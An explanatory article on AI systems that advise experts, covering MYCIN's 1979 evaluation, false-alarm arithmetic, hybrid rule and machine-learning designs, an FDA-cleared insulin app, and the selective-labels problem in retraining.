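# AI systems that advise experts: how they combine written procedures with machine learning, and how they should be tested

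## What is a recommendation system for experts?

A recommendation system for experts is software that takes the facts of one case and proposes an action or a judgement to a specialist, who then decides. The specialist may be a doctor choosing a drug, a judge setting bail, an engineer deciding whether a cracked part can stay in service, or a pilot picking an airport to divert to. The medical version, called clinical decision support, dates from the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which the program matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised body of knowledge, then shows the clinician an assessment or recommendation for that patient.

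A recommendation system for experts gives advice about a particular case, and a qualified person decides whether to act on it. A search engine for medical journals or case law fails the first condition, because it returns documents and leaves the reader to work out what they imply for the patient or client. An autopilot holding altitude fails the second, because it acts without waiting for anyone's approval. The same program can give advice or automate a task, depending on whether someone reviews what it proposes. For example, a program at Heidelberg hospital, which Sutton and colleagues count as decision support, replaced patients' medicines with equivalents from the hospital's approved list and could handle 91.6% of 202 medication consultations automatically, with no errors.

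Consumer recommenders, which suggest products such as films or shoes, also differ in how their suggestions are judged. Only the customer can decide whether a suggestion was good, and a bad one usually does little harm. An antibiotic, however, can be the wrong choice even if the doctor agrees with it. Testing advice to experts therefore requires a *reference standard*, an agreed way of establishing the right answer so that the advice can be scored, such as a laboratory result or a panel's verdict. It also requires an *intended use*, the stated task, users and cases for which the maker offers the system, because a good score on one kind of case is weak evidence of performance on another.

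### Written procedures and learned models

A *written procedure* is a set of instructions for giving advice that people write themselves, as a flowchart, a rule set, a scoring table or a guideline. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, consisted largely of written rules. Shortliffe (1976) translates one of them into English in *Details of the Consultation System*, roughly as follows: if the drug being considered is cephalothin, clindamycin, erythromycin, lincomycin or vancomycin, and the patient has meningitis, then rule the drug out. A specialist can read a rule like this and dispute or delete it if they disagree.

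A *learned model* is a program whose makers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it out. For example, it might predict whether a bacterium will resist a given drug. The laboratory needs a day or two to find out, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long. Physicians in the 1970s could use a figure for the whole hospital. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter on the program's origins, mentions that 82% of *E. coli* samples at Stanford were sensitive to the drug gentamicin. A learned model can estimate the chance of resistance for an individual patient. Its makers might collect records of several thousand past infections, each with the patient's age, earlier antibiotic courses and recent hospital stays, along with the laboratory's eventual finding. A fitting procedure then adjusts the weight on each item until the program's outputs come as close as possible to the laboratory's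 findings. Using these weights instead of a written rule, the program might put a new patient's chance of resistance at 35%, where the hospital-wide figure would suggest 18%.

Clinicians can trace written procedures, whereas learned ones are opaque, according to *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating such systems. But the quality of written procedures depends on the experts who wrote them. *Therapy Decision Support Based on Recommender System Methods* identifies writing and updating the rules as a bottleneck, and adds that rules allow only limited tailoring to the individual. A sound rule can also fail when the patient's record lacks the information it needs. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert designed to get patients vaccinated after spleen removal. The alert depended on an entry in the patient's problem list, but 71% of the patients whose records mentioned the operation had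 no such entry.

Learned models can pick up patterns that no expert has put into words and can weigh many more facts at once. But they also reproduce gaps and biases in the records, and their users often cannot tell why one patient got 35% and another 12%. Resistance also varies from place to place, so a model from one hospital may give misleading results at another. Bosetti, Grant and Catho (2025), in *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, found that learned models remained mostly experimental and that developers had tested many of them only on past records. The systems in everyday use at the US Veterans Health Administration and the UK's National Health Service still used experts' rules. Bosetti and her colleagues think that hybrid systems, whose recommendations depend on both a written procedure and a learned model, may turn out best.

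Large language models are also learned models, fitted to enormous quantities of text. They accept an open-ended question in ordinary language and write out an answer. For expert advice, the open-ended input is the big change. MYCIN's developers deliberately avoided it because they judged free English too hard for the program to understand, as they explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Instead, the program controlled the conversation and asked specific questions that needed only one or two words in reply. A physician who already knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. A visiting researcher built an add-on, BAOBAB, that let users volunteer information at the start, but it never worked well enough to go into the program.

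With a language model, the physician can type in the whole history and ask anything, including follow-up questions. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* contrasts this with rule-based alerts, which often arrive at a bad moment and take little account of the clinical context. But open-ended input also makes the intended use much harder to define. MYCIN's developers knew from its fixed list of questions what their program would have to handle, and testers of a language model have no such list.

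### MYCIN and the blinded test of 1979

MYCIN grew out of evidence that physicians prescribed antibiotics badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti in which a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients given antibiotics. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. MYCIN's developers wanted it to help physicians choose a drug when no infectious disease specialist was available. Early versions did not consider infections by viruses or disease-causing fungi. The developers added these only when they extended the program from blood infections to meningitis.

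The program had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. It worked backwards from the goal of finding a treatment, looking for rules that could establish one, then for the facts those rules needed, and it asked the physician for whatever was missing. Most medical rules are not certain, so each conclusion carried a *certainty factor* between −1 (definitely false) and +1 (definitely true). If an unidentified organism was Gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and grew in air, one rule gave a certainty of 0.8 that it belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the program combined them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so 0.8 and 0.5 made 0.9. These numbers expressed the strength of an expert's judgement and were not calculated from how often the conclusion had proved true.

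A first evaluation of MYCIN, on blood infections, had been encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges were not blinded and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better one. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, and the researchers wrote a summary of each that stopped before treatment began. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty prescribed from these summaries, as did a postdoctoral fellow, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

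Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions, which were presented in random order and a uniform format. None of them knew that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, they wrote down their own recommendation and marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases that left a treatable organism uncovered (of 10) |
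|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten prescribers differed among themselves, which is unsurprising given that a student scored 30%, but it does not show that MYCIN beat the best of the faculty. The safer reading is that MYCIN performed at the level of specialists on ten hard cases, working from tidy summaries. It also prescribed more sparingly than the physicians who had treated the patients. Both covered every treatable organism, but the physicians did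 so by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once, and in six cases one drug or none would have been enough.

The 65% is based on the judges' opinions and is not the share of cases that MYCIN got right. The faculty specialists averaged only 55.5%, which reflects disagreement among the judges as much as the quality of the prescriptions. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges recommended penicillin. The other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. Penicillin covered the organism that the laboratory eventually found, so the advice was right by that standard, but it failed the standard of acceptance by a majority of experts.

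MYCIN never entered routine use. A later workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, attributes this to legal concerns and the 30 minutes it took to enter the data. The developers' own explanation, in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, is probably better. Most physicians were content with how they chose antibiotics. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of which asked for laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. On a busy day, a consultation could have taken half an hour to an hour. Two key medical collaborators were also leaving, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the developers had become more interested in the program's shortcomings as computer science.

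Active work on MYCIN had stopped by late 1978, before the evaluation appeared in print. Over the next five years, new antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules went out of date. The team's next program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy. It replaced a paper form that physicians already had to fill in, and it needed 5 to 7 minutes of their time. It went into limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981.

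### Why most alarms can be false

MYCIN proposed treatments, but many other systems only raise an alarm, such as a warning that a patient may have a blood infection or that a part may fail. Three numbers determine how far an expert should believe such an alarm. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag. The *base rate* is the share of all cases the system checks that have the condition.

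Suppose a system monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have the condition, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. It flags 18 of the 20 patients who have the condition and wrongly flags 98 (10%) of the 980 who do not.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Does not have it | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of 116 alarms 18 are true, or about 16%. This share is the *positive predictive value*, and in general it equals

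sensitivity × base rate ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. People tend to find this surprising, because "90% sensitive and 90% specific" sounds as if nine in ten alarms are correct. Catching every sick patient would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct (to 20 out of 118, or 17%), whereas raising specificity to 99% would bring it to about 65%.

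The base rate depends on where the system is used. In a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, the same system would raise 180 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 69% of its alarms would be true. A hospital that buys a system because of its results in intensive care and installs it on a general ward can end up with mostly false alarms, even though the software hasn't changed. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this problem. The system in the table classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 980 correctly.

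All of this applies equally to written procedures and learned models. Sutton and colleagues relay advice to check the predictive values of clinical rules during both development and deployment. They also note that when too many alerts are trivial, clinicians start to dismiss alerts regardless of importance, so a real warning may go unread.

### Three places where it can go wrong

The advice can be wrong if a rule is out of date, an entry is missing from the record, or the patient is unlike any in the data used to train the model.

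A system's stated confidence can be wrong even when most of its advice is right. If it assigns 90% confidence to each recommendation but only 70% turn out to be right, experts may trust it more than its record justifies. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the advice is right. *CLIN-LLM*, a paper that proposes a hybrid system for diagnosis and treatment, describes early medical language models such as ClinicalBERT as unable to quantify uncertainty and often overconfident in their predictions.

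An expert can accept a bad recommendation, reject a good one, or never look at the advice. Bosetti and colleagues describe COMPASS, a randomised trial of a system meant to reduce antibiotic use in hospitals. Physicians used the system in only one in four of the admissions that involved an antibiotic prescription, and the trial missed its goal. The physicians complained that the system took extra time, but when the researchers timed prescriptions on test cases, it generally took no longer than the ordinary ordering software.

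## How are written procedures and learned models combined?

The way a hybrid system connects its written rules to its learned model determines what can be guaranteed about its advice. If a rule removes an option, either before or after the model ranks the options, the system cannot recommend it. If the rule's output is only one of many inputs to the model, the system may still recommend that option.

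### An antibiotic adviser with three drugs

Imagine a hospital that treats a certain infection with one of three drugs, A, B or C. A patient needs treatment before the laboratory can report which of them will work. An adviser program takes three steps:

1. A written rule checks the patient's allergies. The record lists an allergy to A, so the rule excludes A.
2. A learned model estimates the chance that the infection will resist each remaining drug. It gives 6% for B and 14% for C.
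3. A second written rule accepts only drugs with a chance of resistance under 10%, and takes the lowest if several qualify. Only B qualifies, so the adviser recommends B.

If both estimates had been above 10%, the adviser would have made no recommendation and left the case to the doctor. This is called *deferral*.

Now suppose the patient reacted badly to A last month at another hospital, and nobody has updated the allergy record. Step 1 finds no allergy and keeps A. The model gives A a 4% chance of resistance, which may be accurate, and step 3 picks A because that is the lowest figure. The doctor sees "A: no recorded allergy, 4% chance of resistance". Every step worked as intended and every statement on the screen is true, but the drug could kill the patient. The doctor can still catch the mistake by asking about allergies, if the patient is well enough to answer.

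An outdated record can also list an allergy that later tests ruled out, so step 1 removes A unnecessarily. This usually does less harm than a missing allergy, but it's harder to notice, because the doctor sees a sensible recommendation for B and has no reason to question why A was left out.

A doctor can't discover a wrong resistance estimate by questioning the patient. Suppose the allergy record is correct, but the model's makers fitted it at a hospital where resistance to B is rare. The model estimates a 6% chance of resistance to B when the true chance is 25%. Step 3 passes B because 6% is below the 10% limit. Out of 100 such patients, B would fail in about 25, whereas C would fail in about 14. The laboratory result arrives a day or two later, but a single failure is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, since B would sometimes fail even if 6% were correct.

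The model's errors change the advice only when they move an estimate across the 10% threshold. For B, an estimate of 2% or 9% would have led to the same advice, but 11% would have led to a deferral. Slight inaccuracy near 10% can therefore change the advice more often than much larger inaccuracy on average.

### What each design can guarantee

Kierner and colleagues reviewed hybrid systems in the medical literature from 1992 to 2022 and sorted them into five designs. *Enhancing Medical Learning and Reasoning Systems* (Ng, 2024) uses this taxonomy and describes the systems in each group.

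| Design | How it works | Systems Ng describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules inside the model | Experts' rules form part of the model's structure, and fitting may then adjust them | 34 |
| Model first, then rules | The model's output becomes a fact that the rules use | 17 |
| Rules first, then model | Rules select or convert the data, and the model makes the prediction | 12 |
| Rules guide the training | Rules select or weight the training data, and the model then works alone | 5 |
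| Rules and model side by side | Each gives an answer, and a further step combines the two | 1 |

Ng describes the largest group as highly accurate, even on small datasets, but took the strengths and weaknesses of each design largely from the papers that introduced the systems. Nobody ran the five designs on the same patients, so the comparison can't show which is most accurate. Many systems in the largest group start from experts' rules, such as "if blood pressure is high, risk is high", and then adjust what counts as "high" to fit the data, so the final rule may no longer mean what the expert intended.

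The antibiotic adviser uses two of these designs. Step 1 puts rules before the model, and step 3 puts rules after it.

When rules filter the options and a model ranks the rest, the model cannot recommend an excluded drug, even one it would have rated highly. But if the fact that should trigger the exclusion is missing from the patient's record, the drug stays on the list without any warning. The vaccination alert failed in much the same way for patients whose spleen removal was missing from their problem list. Rules can also be too strict and remove the best drug before the model ranks the list.

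Alternatively, the model makes a proposal and the rules then check it. *Medical-informed machine learning* describes several versions of this: the rules can discard a proposal that conflicts with medical knowledge, flag it, lower its confidence, or call a second model to try again. Discarding gives the same protection as filtering, but if the model proposes only A and a rule discards it, the doctor gets no advice, whereas filtering first would have left B and C to choose from. Flagging guarantees no protection, since the doctor still sees A and can click past the warning. In every version, the rules cover only the dangers that their writers thought of, so a drug may pass only because nobody wrote a rule about it.

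A model can also fill in one value in a flowchart, as in step 3. The system can then recommend only what someone wrote at the end of a branch, but a wrong value leads to the wrong branch. Ng finds this weakness in systems that rely on patients' own accounts of their symptoms. One such system is Ayaresa, an app for rural Ghana that combines learned language processing with rules. If the symptoms are wrong, the rules produce a wrong diagnosis.

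Since 1992, hospitals have had a standard format for writing such rules, called Arden syntax, which Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center and IBM developed. It divides medical knowledge into modules, each with the logic for one decision. A module specifies the event that triggers it, the data it needs, the test it applies and the action that follows. At Columbia, three modules warned of low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin, a combination that can disturb the heart's rhythm. One ran when the pharmacy entered an order for digoxin, and the other two ran when a potassium or digoxin test result came in.

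Hospitals store their data under different names, so an Arden module puts each reference to the local database in curly braces. A hospital that borrows the module has to rewrite the contents of the braces, and this "curly braces problem" has made modules harder to share. The braces would also be a natural place to bring in a learned model's output. The adviser's second rule could fetch its 6% from the model the same way another rule fetches a potassium result, but nothing in the rule's logic would show that the 6% is an estimate rather than a measurement.

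In the reverse arrangement, the output of a rule becomes an input to the model. A guideline might define a "high-risk patient", and the model could use that label along with age and past infections. Experts' knowledge can also determine which inputs the model gets. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, a 2020 review, counted 13 hybrid systems, 8 of which used medical knowledge to select the inputs for a data-driven method. *AIM*, a 2026 design for predicting health risks, uses clinical criteria as a stable base and adds short-term facts from the person's daily life.

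This arrangement guarantees nothing about the final advice. If the allergy to A were only one input among fifty, the model could still rank A first. The model also depends on the guideline's definitions, which is easy to overlook. When a new edition changes the definition of "high-risk", the label goes to different patients, but the model still gives it the weight that suited the old definition. Its advice can therefore get worse even if the model itself hasn't changed.

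### Rules from data, and rules added one exception at a time

Some developers use an algorithm to find patterns in past cases, then express those patterns as if–then rules that experts can inspect. Witschel, Laurenzi and colleagues used this approach to predict unplanned visits by cancer patients, and let medical experts accept, reject or modify the learned rules.

Rules become harder to inspect as their number grows. In 2020, *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of heart failure* combined a decision procedure written by physicians with one learned from patient data. The physicians' version began with signs and symptoms, while the learned version began with a measurement of how well the heart pumps. Combining them revealed that the physicians' version had no path for patients whose symptoms were unavailable. Filling this gap let the system cover more patients but drastically increased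 the number of rules. An expert can check twenty rules in an afternoon, but reviewers can only check a sample of several thousand, so some of the rules may still reflect a quirk in the records.

With *ripple-down rules*, an expert reviews the system's advice on real cases and adds a rule only when the advice is wrong. Suppose the system recommends a full dose of B for a patient with failing kidneys. A specialist objects and names the feature that makes this case different. The program attaches an exception to the rule that produced the advice, "unless the kidneys are failing, in which case halve the dose", and stores the case. If a later patient with failing kidneys needs a different treatment, the expert adds an exception to that exception and must name a feature that distinguishes the new patient from the stored one.

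The advantage is that a correction doesn't change advice that experts have already accepted for the stored cases. The expert also only needs to explain why this case differs from the last one, without having to understand the whole rule base. Pacific Knowledge Systems sells a product of this kind, and Hyundai Steel funded another.

But the rules can improve only where someone notices a mistake. If doctors at the hospital routinely overlook a certain side effect, no one will add an exception for it. An exception also applies only to the rule it was added to. If a different rule recommends B for another infection, someone has to enter the warning about kidneys again. Every new exception also changes a system already in use, just as retraining a learned model does.

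### A laboratory-results system from 2026

*A Hybrid AI and Rule-Based Decision Support System for Disease Diagnosis* (Maqsood, Sajid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a learned model suggests diagnoses and written rules confirm them. The researchers work for CureMD, which supplies medical record software, and used records of 593,055 patients from 547 US primary care centres.

The model takes a patient's age, gender and laboratory results from the past year, and ranks 11 groups of diseases plus "normal". It then suggests further tests that could confirm the most likely diagnoses. When the results arrive, the system compares them with rules that a panel of physicians extracted from clinical guidelines. Each rule contains a test, a value, a unit and a comparison such as "greater than". If the results meet all of a rule's criteria, the system confirms the diagnosis and assigns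 its code. The rules cover 59 conditions.

Maqsood and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model ranked the patient's recorded diagnosis first 31.18% of the time and in the top five 83.10% of the time. The list has only 12 entries, and some are far more common than others, which makes a high top-five figure easier to reach. The paper's patient counts make it possible to compare the model with a program that ignores the laboratory results and always lists the most common groups.

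| Length of list | Model | Always listing the commonest groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 66.4% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 64.6% |

The model clearly learned something, but a fixed list would have achieved most of the 83%. That figure is also an average, and results varied widely between diseases. The top five included the right group for 94% of patients with upper respiratory infections, but for only 53% with an underactive thyroid and 49% with ischaemic heart disease. Among patients with none of the listed diseases, the model put "normal" first only about half the time.

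These gaps matter because when heart disease isn't on the list, the system doesn't suggest a test for it. Unless the doctor orders one anyway, even a perfect set of rules would miss these patients, because there would be no test result to apply the rules to.

The paper reports no score for the rules alone or for the rules and model together, so its claim that combining them overcomes the weaknesses of each is untested. The test patients came from the same pool of records as the training patients, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. Laboratory results alone also leave out symptoms, vital signs and social history, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's list of disease groups appears to swap two codes, giving E55 for abnormal blood fats and E78 for vitamin D deficiency. This is probably a typing error, but the same error in a rule that assigns codes would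 put a wrong diagnosis in the patient's record.

### Language models and fixed protocols

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The patient can talk to it in ordinary language, while a protocol that a clinician has approved sets the dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classes it as a drug-dose calculator. UpDoc advises patients rather than experts, but it is one of the clearest examples of this division of work, which systems that advise experts could also use.

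The FDA's clearance documents (2025) describe how the app works. The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The app works out the next dose "based solely" on the clinician's protocol. A single adjustment can't exceed 20% unless the clinician chooses another limit. The app also has a form of deferral: if the patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

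The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* separates a Conversation Service from a Clinical Service. It also allows the company to make certain changes without a new application, as long as they preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

Neither document contains the words "language model". The company announced in June 2026 that its platform uses language models to talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, warned that the announcement might concern a newer device. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) links the announcement to K253281, and the law firm McGuireWoods also discusses the two together. The announced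 device is probably the one cleared under K253281, but the public record doesn't identify the language model.

If the protocol sets the dose, the language model can't invent one. Innolitics argues that the greater risk is the model picking out the wrong facts from the conversation. A patient might say, "It was 190 yesterday, no, sorry, that was Monday, today it's 110." If the model records 190, the protocol will calculate the dose from the wrong reading. The 20% limit reduces the effect of a single mistake. Someone on 20 units can go no higher than 24. But four increases of 20% in a row would take the dose to about 41 units, and a protocol can allow an increase as often as every three days. The clinician's maximum dose would then be the main protection. The app will also fail to lock if a patient mentions dizziness in passing and the model doesn't record it as a symptom.

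The FDA cleared UpDoc as equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator that patients typed their readings into. The company tested the software, its security and whether people could use it safely, but did no clinical testing. The documents give no figure for how often the conversation produces a wrong entry, although conversation is one of the main differences between the two products.

A language model can play a larger part by writing the advice itself. Usually, a program searches a collection of guidelines for passages relevant to the doctor's question, and the model uses them to write an answer. Nothing forces the answer to follow the guidelines. Suppose the hospital's guideline recommends antibiotic B "unless local resistance exceeds 10%", and a separate document gives the local rate as 25%. If the search finds only the guideline, the model may recommend B and cite the guideline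 correctly. The doctor can check the citation, which is an advantage over an unexplained number, but the cited page appears to support the advice.

In August 2026, the FDA published a nonbinding discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper would count false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure and have makers test the finished device instead of the language model alone. For an AI adviser that looks up guidelines, the test would presumably include the search program and the document collection.

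In a more cautious design, experts write all the advice and the language model only chooses what to show, so it can't invent advice but can omit a recommendation that the user needs. *RecGen* (2025) describes software in which experts enter if–then rules in a spreadsheet. Its developers used it to advise Latvian schools on reducing the food that pupils leave on their plates. They also tested whether a language model could select the recommendations relevant to a user's question. The model averaged 74.1% accuracy, and they concluded that grouping similar recommendations with a clustering algorithm would work better.

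### When the rules and the model disagree

The antibiotic adviser's parts can't directly contradict each other because each handles a different question. Conflicts can arise in systems where both parts handle the same question. For example, a hospital's guideline might list antibiotic B as the first choice for an infection, while the model estimates a 30% chance that this patient's infection is resistant to B. The designers have to decide in advance whether the system should follow the guideline, follow the model, or refer the case to the doctor and show both results.

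Whether the rule or the model should prevail when they conflict depends on the kind of rule. "Never give A to a patient who is allergic to it" is a prohibition, and it should hold however low the model's estimate of resistance to A. "Use B first" is a default that suits most patients, but a good model may use information about a particular patient that wasn't available when the guideline was written, such as three recent courses of B. A hospital that always follows the rule gains nothing from the model in such cases, while one that always follows the model may break prohibitions. Many written procedures mix the two kinds of rule without labelling them, so somebody has to sort them before the procedure is combined with a model.

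Departing from a default has drawbacks even when the model is right. If a patient's treatment changes whenever the model's estimate does, the next doctor may struggle to understand the plan. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues link the slow adoption of learned models to concerns about consistency and continuity of care. They compare the models with established protocols as well as with patient data.

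A small test from 2020 gives some idea of the drawbacks of sending disagreements to an expert, even though doing so seems safe. *A hybrid AI approach for supporting clinical diagnosis* combined experts' rules with a learned decision tree to diagnose ADHD in adults and compared the results with specialists' diagnoses of 69 patients.

| System | Diagnosed | Ruled out | Referred to an expert | Wrong |
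|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 14 | 24 | 31 | 3 |
| Model alone | 39 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Combined | 12 | 23 | 34 | 3 |

The combined system made five fewer mistakes than the model alone, but it referred half the patients. It made the same number of mistakes as the rules alone and referred three more patients. With so few patients, these differences could easily be chance, but on these figures the learned model added only extra referrals to what the rules achieved. The combined system would have looked like a clear success if a paper had compared it only with the model.

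Agreement between the rules and the model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both usually rely on the same record. Suppose the rules are wrong in 5% of cases and the model in 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.5% of cases. But if 3% of records contain a mistake that misleads both, both will be wrong in at least 3% of cases, six times as many. In those cases, the agreement would give the doctor more confidence in advice based on a bad entry.

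### Why readable rules do not explain the whole system

If a doctor asks why the adviser chose B, it can clearly explain that the patient is allergic to A, C's chance of resistance is above 10%, and B's is below 10%. This explanation accurately describes how the adviser applied the rules. But the choice between B and C depended entirely on the model's two resistance estimates, and the rules contain no reason for either estimate.

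Developers often try to fill this gap with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. Maqsood and colleagues use it in their laboratory system. A simplified SHAP display for drug B might start from the hospital's average resistance of 18%, subtract 7 points because the patient has had no recent hospital stay and 5 because of no recent antibiotics, and arrive at 6%. The doctor can see from this what the model relied on and could spot an absurd reason, such as the patient's room number. But the doctor can't see whether 7 points is the right amount to subtract, because the wrong estimate of 6% from the other hospital would come with an equally tidy breakdown.

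Explainability also depends on where the rules are applied. Ng lists it as a strength of systems that apply rules first and a model second, but in these systems the rules explain only what went into the model. The final prediction is as opaque as it would be without them, which is why one of Ng's examples, a system for diagnosing knee arthritis, needs SHAP.

Translating a learned model into rules doesn't necessarily make its diagnoses easier to explain or check. *Early detection of mild cognitive impairment through neuropsychological tests in population screenings* translates a collection of decision trees into formal rules and adds a rule that combines their results into a diagnosis. A clinician can read any one of these rules, but it explains little about a diagnosis that depends on many trees. Even reading all of them doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

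To decide whether to trust the 6% estimate, a doctor needs to know how often infections with estimates near 6% turned out to be resistant at this hospital. That information comes from following up past patients, not from the rules or a SHAP display.

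## What happens when the system keeps learning from its own use?

A hospital that follows up past patients can also use the results to change the system's advice. A *locked system* stays the same until its maker releases a new version. With *periodic retraining*, the maker refits the learned model to recent cases at intervals, perhaps every six months, and the system stays locked between releases. An *adaptive system* keeps changing during use as new cases arrive, so two patients with identical records could get different advice a few days apart.

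FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) describes a range from devices that change once a year or less, which it calls primarily locked, to devices that change continuously. When the guidance came out, the trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. Much of what researchers know about continuous adaptation in medicine therefore comes from theory and simulation.

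### What the system learns from

To learn from its own use, a system needs some signal of whether its past advice was good or bad. Three signals are available, and the model learns something different from each.

| Signal | Example in the antibiotic adviser | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The laboratory finds that the infection resists drug B | Match laboratory results, for patients who have one |
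| Expert correction | A specialist changes B to C and gives a reason | Agree with specialists, including when they share a mistake |
| Acceptance | The doctor clicks "accept" | Propose what doctors will accept |

A doctor's acceptance of the advice is the easiest signal to collect, because the software records it immediately for every patient, whereas outcomes can take days or years. But the doctor accepts or rejects the advice before anyone knows whether it was right, so acceptance measures how convincing the advice was at the time.

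Suppose treatment B cures 80% of a certain group of patients and treatment C cures 90%. Doctors know B well and accept it 95% of the time, but they accept the less familiar C only 70% of the time. A model trained on outcomes will learn to recommend C, while one trained on acceptance will learn to recommend B, which fails twice as often. Training on acceptance can also distort the confidence shown on the screen. If doctors accept advice more readily when the screen shows 97% confidence than when it shows 80%, and training can alter that number, it will drift upwards regardless of how likely the advice is to be right.

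Acceptance contains some information about correctness. A doctor who knows about the patient's allergy will reject A, and the model can learn from that. But training on acceptance removes only the mistakes that doctors can spot, so the acceptance rate rises while the remaining errors become harder to catch. Corrections with reasons attached, as in ripple-down rules, are more useful, though they still show what a specialist preferred and not what would have cured the patient.

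### Outcomes recorded for only some patients

Training on outcomes avoids this problem, but some outcomes are never recorded. The adviser can learn whether an infection resisted B only if someone took a *culture*, a sample from which the laboratory grows the organism and tests drugs against it. Doctors tend to take cultures from patients who aren't getting better.

Suppose 1,000 patients receive B and 100 of them have resistant infections. Doctors take cultures from 60% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900.

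| | Cultured | Not cultured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant to B | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not resistant | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A model retrained on the 150 cultures will estimate that 40% of infections resist B, when the true figure is 10%. Each patient's risk of resistance varies around the average, so with a true average of 10%, many patients fall below the adviser's 10% limit. With an estimated average of 40%, hardly any will, and the adviser will stop recommending B to patients whom B would have cured. This happens even though every culture result was correct. Collecting more cultures in the same way wouldn't help, since 10,000 patients would yield 1,500 cultures and the same 40%.

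Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains it as a difference between two probabilities. The hospital wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of resistance given a patient's record, but the model estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of resistance given that record and a doctor's decision to test.

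The problem appears wherever a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the examples of bail, where courts learn about re-arrest only among defendants whom a judge released, and child welfare, where agencies learn about some outcomes only in cases that staff chose to investigate. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan. If a lending model wrongly rejects some type of applicant, the bank will never collect the repayment data needed to correct the model.

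The simplest fix is to culture patients at random. If the hospital cultured 200 of the 1,000 patients this way, it would expect about 20 resistant results, or 10%. Chance alone could easily move that estimate anywhere from 6% to 14%, which is a wide range for a system with a limit at 10%. Getting the estimate within 2 points would take about 860 cultures. The drawbacks are extra laboratory work and some discomfort for patients who had no medical need for the test. They are much more serious in other fields, because a court would have to release defendants whom the judge thought dangerous to get a random sample.

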